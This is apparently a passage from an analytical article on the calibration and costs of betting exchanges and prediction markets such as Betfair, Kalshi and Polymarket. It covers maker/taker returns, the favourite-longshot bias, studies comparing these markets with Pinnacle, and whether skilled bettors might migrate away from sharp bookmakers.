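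In the model, takers also lose more per unit staked on outsiders than on favourites, because the odds they accept overstate every team's chance by roughly the same number of percentage points, which is a larger share of an outsider's chance. Whelan found this pattern in takers' returns. Betfair's last traded odds can therefore be unbiased forecasts even though people who accept offers there face a favourite-longshot bias.

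The makers' 0.6% average profit is hard to earn reliably. The return on a single bet had a standard deviation of 198%, so a maker with that average profit would need about 436,000 independent bets for it to reach two standard errors. Whelan also warns that the figure covers only accepted offers. If news breaks that a striker is injured, quick bettors will take the offers that have become too generous, while offers that are better for the maker may stay in the queue unmatched.

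The favourable evidence also covers only bets placed before the match or early in it. Late in the second half, by about the 87th minute, takers backing the least likely outcomes lost around 70% of their stakes, and makers betting on unlikely outcomes did almost as badly. Takers who backed strong favourites made small profits. The economist Lionel Page had found something similar on an older prediction market and named it the "Yogi Berra effect", after the baseball player's line that it ain't over till it's over. Whelan suggests that people watching a match live judge probabilities too quickly.

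### Low-priced contracts on Kalshi

Kalshi's prices show a much stronger bias than Betfair's did before kick-off. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 contracts from Kalshi's opening in 2021 to April 2025, on subjects such as inflation, the weather and the Oscars. They recorded each contract's last price and its daily prices for up to ten days before that. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts costing more than 50 cents made a small profit.

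The losses are large even though the forecasting errors are small. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time overstates the probability by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average, before fees.

The study's average return of about −20% counts every contract equally, whatever its price, so it does not measure the overall cost of trading on Kalshi. For example, if contracts priced at 5 cents win 3% of the time, their buyers lose 40% on average, while people who buy the other side at 95 cents win 97% of the time and gain 2.1%. The two returns average −19%, but traders as a group lose nothing before fees, because one side loses the same 2 cents per contract that the other gains.

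The fee is a better guide to the cost. In those years Kalshi charged takers 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars. Someone who accepted a price of 50 cents paid 51.75 cents in total, equivalent to odds of 1.93. That is slightly worse than 1.95 at a sharp bookmaker, before counting any gap between the "yes" and "no" offers. Kalshi began charging makers too after April 2025.

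Takers lost 31.5% on average and makers 9.6%, again with every contract counted equally. Takers paid the fees and bought more of the cheapest contracts. As on Betfair, they also accepted worse prices to be certain of trading. But disagreement among traders can't alone explain why makers also lost money on cheap contracts. To reproduce those losses, Bürgi and colleagues had to assume that traders slightly overestimate small probabilities.

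These results are weak evidence about sport, because Kalshi added it only in early 2025 and the study doesn't report it separately. Studies of sports contracts are more favourable. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of games in major leagues. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so near its end. Kalshi's parlays, which pay only if several bets all win, cost more than the individual prices justified, and the excess grew with the number of bets.

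*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) examined 3,869 Polymarket contracts on basketball games and found that pregame prices were well calibrated and became more informative as tip-off approached. Traders on these markets therefore cannot assume that every cheap sports contract is overpriced.

### Comparisons with sharp bookmakers

The literature lacks good comparisons of Pinnacle with Betfair, Polymarket or Kalshi on the same sporting events at the same time. The closest study, Aktuğ and Torul's *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (2026), is about politics. It collected the implied probability of a Trump victory in 2024 from nine firms at five-minute intervals and estimated how much of the new information in their shared price came from each firm. Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85%, and no bookmaker accounted for more than 11%.

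The main analysis leaves Pinnacle out because its data began only in July, so it can't show that Pinnacle follows the exchanges. The bookmakers' odds also came from periodic snapshots, so a bookmaker that moved first could appear to have moved later. Even the firm that reacts first may not be the most accurate.

Aktuğ and Torul also found that Polymarket's prices led Betfair's over five-minute intervals, while Betfair's led over an hour. They attribute this to Polymarket setting its prices by formula, whereas people post the offers on Betfair. But according to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), Polymarket had replaced its formula in 2022 with an order book, a list of customers' offers.

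The exchanges also differed from each other in accuracy. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored forecasts of the 2024 presidential race, and Polymarket had better Brier scores than Kalshi in every state the study compared. Trump won those states, so whichever market rated his chances higher was bound to score better, and one election can't show which market is the better forecaster.

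The undergraduate thesis *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks* (Cotti, 2026) compared Kalshi with DraftKings on 285 NFL games at three points in the week before each game. Kalshi had a slightly better Brier score, but the difference was only marginally significant. DraftKings is also a weak benchmark, at least judging by Data Golf's results.

The sample is far too small for this kind of question. Suppose one market always gives the true probability in fairly even contests and the other is always off by *d*. The average difference in their log loss is about 2*d*², and its standard deviation for a single game is about 2*d*. For the difference to reach two standard errors, the number of games must be about

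*n* = (2 × 2*d* / 2*d*²)² = (2/*d*)².

Detecting an error of two percentage points would take 10,000 games, and detecting an error of one point would take 40,000. With 285 games, the worse market would have to be off by about twelve points for the error to be detectable. A useful comparison between Pinnacle and an exchange would therefore need many seasons from many leagues, with both sets of odds recorded at the same minute. Betfair's historical files could supply the exchange odds, but Pinnacle's odds have been harder to get since it closed its public data feed in 2025.

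### If skilled bettors move

Pinnacle's odds depend partly on what it learns from skilled customers, so losing those customers to prediction markets could make its odds less accurate. Networked raises this possibility in the same article that questions Pinnacle's recent record. It argues that skilled bettors want low costs, no bans and no limits on their stakes. Prediction markets have little reason to ban winners, because winners' profits come from other customers. The stakes these markets can take depend on how much other people are offering to bet.

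The markets are large enough to matter. Customers traded over $20 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket in April 2026, nearly two-thirds of it on sport, according to data cited by The Sling, a publication on competition policy. Costs can also be low. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that Polymarket's listed prices for an event added up to 100.75% on average across 44 events at a football tournament. But listed prices can understate what a taker pays. In the match that Networked checked, buying all three outcomes cost $1.03 for a certain return of $1, a margin slightly above Pinnacle's usual one. Over $45,000 was available on each outcome.

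None of this shows that skilled bettors have left Pinnacle. Trading volume doesn't reveal who is trading or where they used to bet. Many of Kalshi's customers are Americans, whom Pinnacle doesn't accept, so their bets may never have informed its odds. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the possible decline in the quality of Pinnacle's football odds began in 2023–24, at least a year before Kalshi offered sport.

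Betfair's history also suggests that bettors would be slow to leave Pinnacle for prediction markets. Betfair has been an alternative for more than twenty years without displacing Pinnacle. In Whelan's model, an exchange where few offers are matched has wide gaps between prices, which discourage bettors from accepting offers and keep matches rare. A busy exchange has narrow gaps, which attract more bettors. Betfair has about 90% of exchange betting even though it takes 20% of a customer's annual profits above £25,000 and 40% above £100,000, charges its competitors don't make. Successful bettors apparently accept these charges because they can place large bets there. The same advantage could keep them at Pinnacle until a prediction market reliably lets them bet as much.

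Even if informed bettors left for an exchange, Pinnacle's closing odds might not get much worse. Suppose these bettors push the exchange's price on a team to 53% while Pinnacle still offers 1.95 on each side. Anyone who trusts the exchange can back the team at Pinnacle for an expected profit of 3.4%, and those bets give Pinnacle a reason to cut its odds. Such bets remain profitable until Pinnacle's break-even rate on the team reaches 53%. Pinnacle could also copy the exchange. In an even contest, its odds would then stay within about a percentage point of the exchange's, but they would move later and repeat the exchange's mistakes.

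A change of this kind would show up in the order of price movements before it showed up in match results. If Pinnacle's odds on big football matches began to move consistently after the exchanges' odds, that would be evidence that Pinnacle was losing its best sources of information. Checking this would require the exact time of every change in Pinnacle's odds, which the snapshots in the election study couldn't provide.
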